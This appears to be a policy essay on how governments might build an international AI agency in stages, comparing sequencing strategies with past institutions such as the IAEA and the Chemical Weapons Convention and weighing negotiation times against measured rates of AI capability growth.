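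Ten of the 17 attempts either agreed on their main text or failed to in 1944–48 or 1987–96. In both periods, a major conflict had just ended or was ending, and the United States had unusual influence. These cases are a weak guide to what happens when two powerful rivals are competing and neither expects to lose. Two closer cases are the IAEA talks of the 1950s, which produced an agency that initially placed almost no limits on either rival, and the chemical weapons talks before 1990, which reached no agreement on a worldwide treaty until the rivalry had ended.

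## In what order an AI agency could be built

Most people who want an AI agency expect governments to build it in stages, but they disagree about which stage should come first. *Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) gives a general explanation of why states work in stages. States sometimes move to close cooperation in one "big bang", but more often they begin with something smaller, such as a non-binding declaration or an agreement among a few countries. They start small because they are unsure how serious the problem is, what their partners can and will do, and how people at home and abroad will react. A limited commitment lets a government find out before it promises more.

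According to Abbott and Snidal, states can make an agreement more demanding, admit more countries, or make their commitments more legally binding. Each approach suits a different kind of uncertainty. For example, a government that doubts the dangers of AI might accept an undemanding agreement with every country, while one that distrusts particular countries might prefer a demanding agreement that excludes them.

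There are four main ideas for the order of steps toward an AI agency:

1. a scientific panel, then standards, then inspection and binding rules;
2. a small group of committed states that admits others later;
3. a bargain between the United States and China, with a wider treaty around it;
4. a complete draft statute, ready for governments to adopt after a shock.

### Starting with a panel

In November 2026, Guterres argued for starting with shared evidence and standards. At a summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown, he urged governments to begin talks on a framework for AI risks and said they were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He suggested starting with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, The Express Tribune reported. The next day, he told the Security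 Council that governments should use the UN's panel and dialogue to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take up the proposal. One candidate for the post called in September for AI rules comparable to those for nuclear weapons, as Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported.

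Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in China, also wants duties to grow gradually, but within a treaty organization from the start. *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) proposes a framework convention followed by protocols. One protocol could create a facility for evaluating advanced models and another a shared pool of computing power, each with its own voting rules. The organization would harmonize safety standards and monitor compliance. Huang calls it WAICO, but the WAICO that governments founded in July 2026 appears to have no power to monitor its members.

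A plan that starts with a panel is most likely to stall when governments try to add an inspectorate. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an agreement "hard" when its obligations are precise and legally binding and a third party has authority to apply them. Governments can relax any of these features. For example, they could agree on a precise test for dangerous AI capabilities without requiring anyone to use it. For an inspectorate, however, companies must be obliged to admit inspectors, and someone outside the inspected country must judge the results. Past panels did not gain such powers themselves.

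The United States voted against the UN panel's members and is relying on its companies instead. In September, company leaders invited by President Trump signed a deal that mostly left them to regulate themselves, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

### Starting with committed states

Many international organizations start with few members and grow. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that this can be a deliberate and rational strategy. States that are keen to cooperate can agree on demanding rules among themselves, then admit others as they become willing to accept those rules. This can produce deeper cooperation than including every state from the start.

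Suppose nine governments must choose a level of strictness for AI inspections, from 1 to 9, and each prefers a different level. If all nine decide by majority vote, they will settle on 5, the middle preference. If the three strictest governments start alone, they will settle on 8. A government that prefers 6 may still join if membership brings something valuable, such as access to advanced chips. But if all nine join and vote again, the level will fall back to 5. The founders can avoid this by admitting other governments only once they want strict rules themselves, or by requiring a large majority to loosen the rules.

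Gilligan (2004) replies that some important organizations did not select their members this way. GATT took in India in 1948, although India was one of the most protectionist countries, and later gave former colonies of its members easy entry. The founders of the International Monetary Fund, which opened with 39 members in 1946, also wanted as many countries as possible to join. However, GATT's members could each commit to different tariffs, so admitting a protectionist country did not have to weaken the other members' commitments. Letting countries accept different levels of inspection would be riskier for AI, since a single poorly inspected country might build a dangerous system.

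Belfield proposes an AI agency that would grow out of cooperation among allies. The allies' national testing institutes would first evaluate advanced models and strengthen their network. Governments would then develop safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Under a separate agreement, countries that did not meet the agency's standards could not import the best AI chips.

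This plan's leverage comes from control over chips. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods under comparable export controls each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. But an excluded country could respond by making its own chips. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2025), by Zeng Yi, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and other experts, argues that controls have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may erode the lead of the countries that impose them.

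A small group is most likely to stall when it tries to bring in a major AI power that did not help write its rules. China would have little reason to accept inspection by an American-led group if it could do without the group's chips. If the United States stayed out too, the group would include few of the leading AI companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of three books on technology and power, Chesterman (2025) sees a "catastrophic mismatch" between who could govern AI and who has an interest in doing so.

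Waiting for a major power to join would also be more dangerous for an AI agency than it was for the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA's oil stocks protected its members even while France stayed out, but rules for AI companies in member countries would not protect those countries from a dangerous system built elsewhere.

### Starting with the United States and China

The argument for a US–China bargain is that neither country will accept strict limits on its own AI companies while the other is free to continue. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would limit the computing power developers could use to train AI, track advanced chips and check how they were used. The researchers acknowledged that governments did not yet have the political will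 for it.

How hard a treaty is to negotiate depends on whom it restricts. The superpowers agreed more quickly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly limited other countries, than on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened their own factories to inspectors. The United States and China could probably agree more easily to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists than to restrict their own companies. But a treaty that restricted only others would place few limits on the most capable systems, and other countries would want something in return for joining.

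This order is most likely to stall at mutual verification. The communication channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 does not require either to admit the other's inspectors. Each would find it harder to trust that the other was keeping to limits on training without access to its data centres, some of which may also be used for military work. As with atomic inspections in 1946, checks thorough enough to reassure one side could expose the other's secrets.

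### Preparing a statute for a shock

Governments that already have a complete draft can act while they are still focused on a crisis. Existing IAEA guidelines helped negotiators draft the two Chernobyl conventions in less than four weeks. The American non-profit's draft agreement could be kept ready for such a moment, since its drafters did not expect governments to adopt it immediately.

A prepared statute is most likely to stall immediately after the shock, when governments decide which parts to accept. Governments agreed to notify one another about nuclear accidents after Chernobyl but refused compulsory safety reviews after Fukushima. If a draft covered both incident reporting and inspection, they might likewise adopt only the reporting rules. The drafters could put reporting and inspection in separate agreements so that a dispute over inspection did not delay reporting, but this would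 also make inspection easier to reject.

The draft could also become outdated before anyone needed it. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep depending largely on computing power, and concedes that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms or training across scattered sites changed this. A statute with a fixed limit on computing power could then miss some of the most dangerous systems. Drafters could put technical limits in annexes that a council can update, as ICAO does with its standards.

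### One agency or several

If governments created several bodies, they could work on several tasks at once. Klein and Patrick expect separate institutions to assess the science, set standards, share the benefits of AI and protect collective security. These could have different members and develop at different speeds. A programme that trains engineers in poorer countries could continue during a dispute between the United States and China over inspection.

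The disadvantage is that no one would be in charge. Klein and Patrick warn of gaps, duplicated work and "forum shopping", in which governments take an issue to whichever institution suits them best. Dissatisfied countries could also create rival bodies. Several small groups could leave many countries out. Chesterman cites a UN review of prominent efforts to govern AI internationally, which found that seven countries took part in all of them and more than 100 took part in none.

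The World Internet Conference experts favour a system centred on the UN, partly to reduce fragmentation. A central agency would also be able to bargain better, because it could offer technology to countries that accepted inspection, as the IAEA did. Belfield and Huang both combine safety rules with access to AI or computing power. If WAICO already provides technology without requiring inspection, a later agency will have less to offer. So although separate bodies may make the early steps easier, they may also make later steps harder.

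### Founding times and the pace of AI

Chesterman relates the problem of timing to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. When a technology is new, governments can control it fairly easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, control has become difficult and expensive.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress partly by the length of tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Dividing a founding period in months by 3.6 gives the number of doublings that would fit into it. The last column shows the result if doubling took twice as long.

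| Founding period | Months | Doublings every 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Growth if doubling took 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency: Washington conference to agreement | 9 | 2.5 | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| WAICO: Chinese proposal to signing | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| IAEA: Eisenhower's speech to entry into force | 44 | 12.2 | About 4,800 times | 69 times |
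| Chemical Weapons Convention: signing to entry into force | 51 | 14.2 | About 18,000 times | 136 times |

If the current trend continued for the 44 months it took to found the IAEA, the length of task AI can complete would grow from eight hours to about 19 years of full-time human work. This is not a forecast, since the trend may end long before then.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, so founding the IAEA would have taken between 11 and 14 doublings. But the analysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

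Performance on tests may also overstate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold difference equals about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than projections from METR's data.

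Other evidence suggests that progress is speeding up. METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

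Even at the slower doubling time in the table, AI could change greatly during a negotiation as long as the IAEA's. By the time governments agreed on how to inspect one kind of system, companies might have moved on to another.

### Ways to save time

Governments can start an interim body or apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. Both methods mainly save time after governments have agreed on a text. The IAEA took 44 months to found, and its founders spent 34 of them agreeing on a text. Even if the agency had opened the day they approved the statute, its founding would have lasted more than nine doublings at METR's rate.

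A treaty can also let its members expand an organization's powers without negotiating another treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, can tighten existing limits by vote. An AI agency's members could similarly vote to update its tests and decide which models they apply to. Huang's protocols would probably be slower, since governments normally have to ratify each one. But states must first agree to be bound by later votes, and they are likely to resist this most when the votes concern inspection.

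The review of the UN's AI bodies in 2027 or 2028 could give them more work, but not binding powers over states.

Training staff before an agency receives its mandate is useful in any of the four orders. The national AI institutes have found that small differences in method can change test results, and they can work on this problem without waiting for a treaty. They could also run trial inspections at companies that volunteer. Similar trials helped chemical weapons negotiators learn how to protect secrets without making inspection useless. Trial inspections might therefore shorten negotiations as well as preparations, although a successful trial would not oblige any government to accept real inspections.

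### When a weak body delays a stronger one

One objection to starting small is that a weak body could reduce the pressure to create a strong one. A government that opposed inspection could support a panel, point to its work as proof of action and ask everyone to wait for the next report. Some American officials supported the climate panel in the 1980s partly to delay action. AI companies could use an agreement on self-regulation in the same way.

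The usual defense of starting with a weak body is that the alternative is often to have none. Governments unwilling to accept inspection will not necessarily accept it just because there is no panel. A weak body can also reduce the uncertainties that Abbott and Snidal describe. The climate panel's first report helped start treaty negotiations, whatever some of its sponsors had intended. The IAEA began with few powers over its members, but it already had staff and inspection methods when governments wanted it to have stronger ones.

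This answer is less convincing if a body can continue indefinitely without a decision on its powers. Founders could set a date by which governments must strengthen it, renew it or let it close. The provisional aviation organization had a three-year limit, and FATF worked under temporary mandates for its first three decades. A deadline would make the decision harder to postpone, but it would also give opponents a chance to close the body. Even a short deadline might be slow for AI, since a two-year mandate would last for almost seven doublings at METR's rate.
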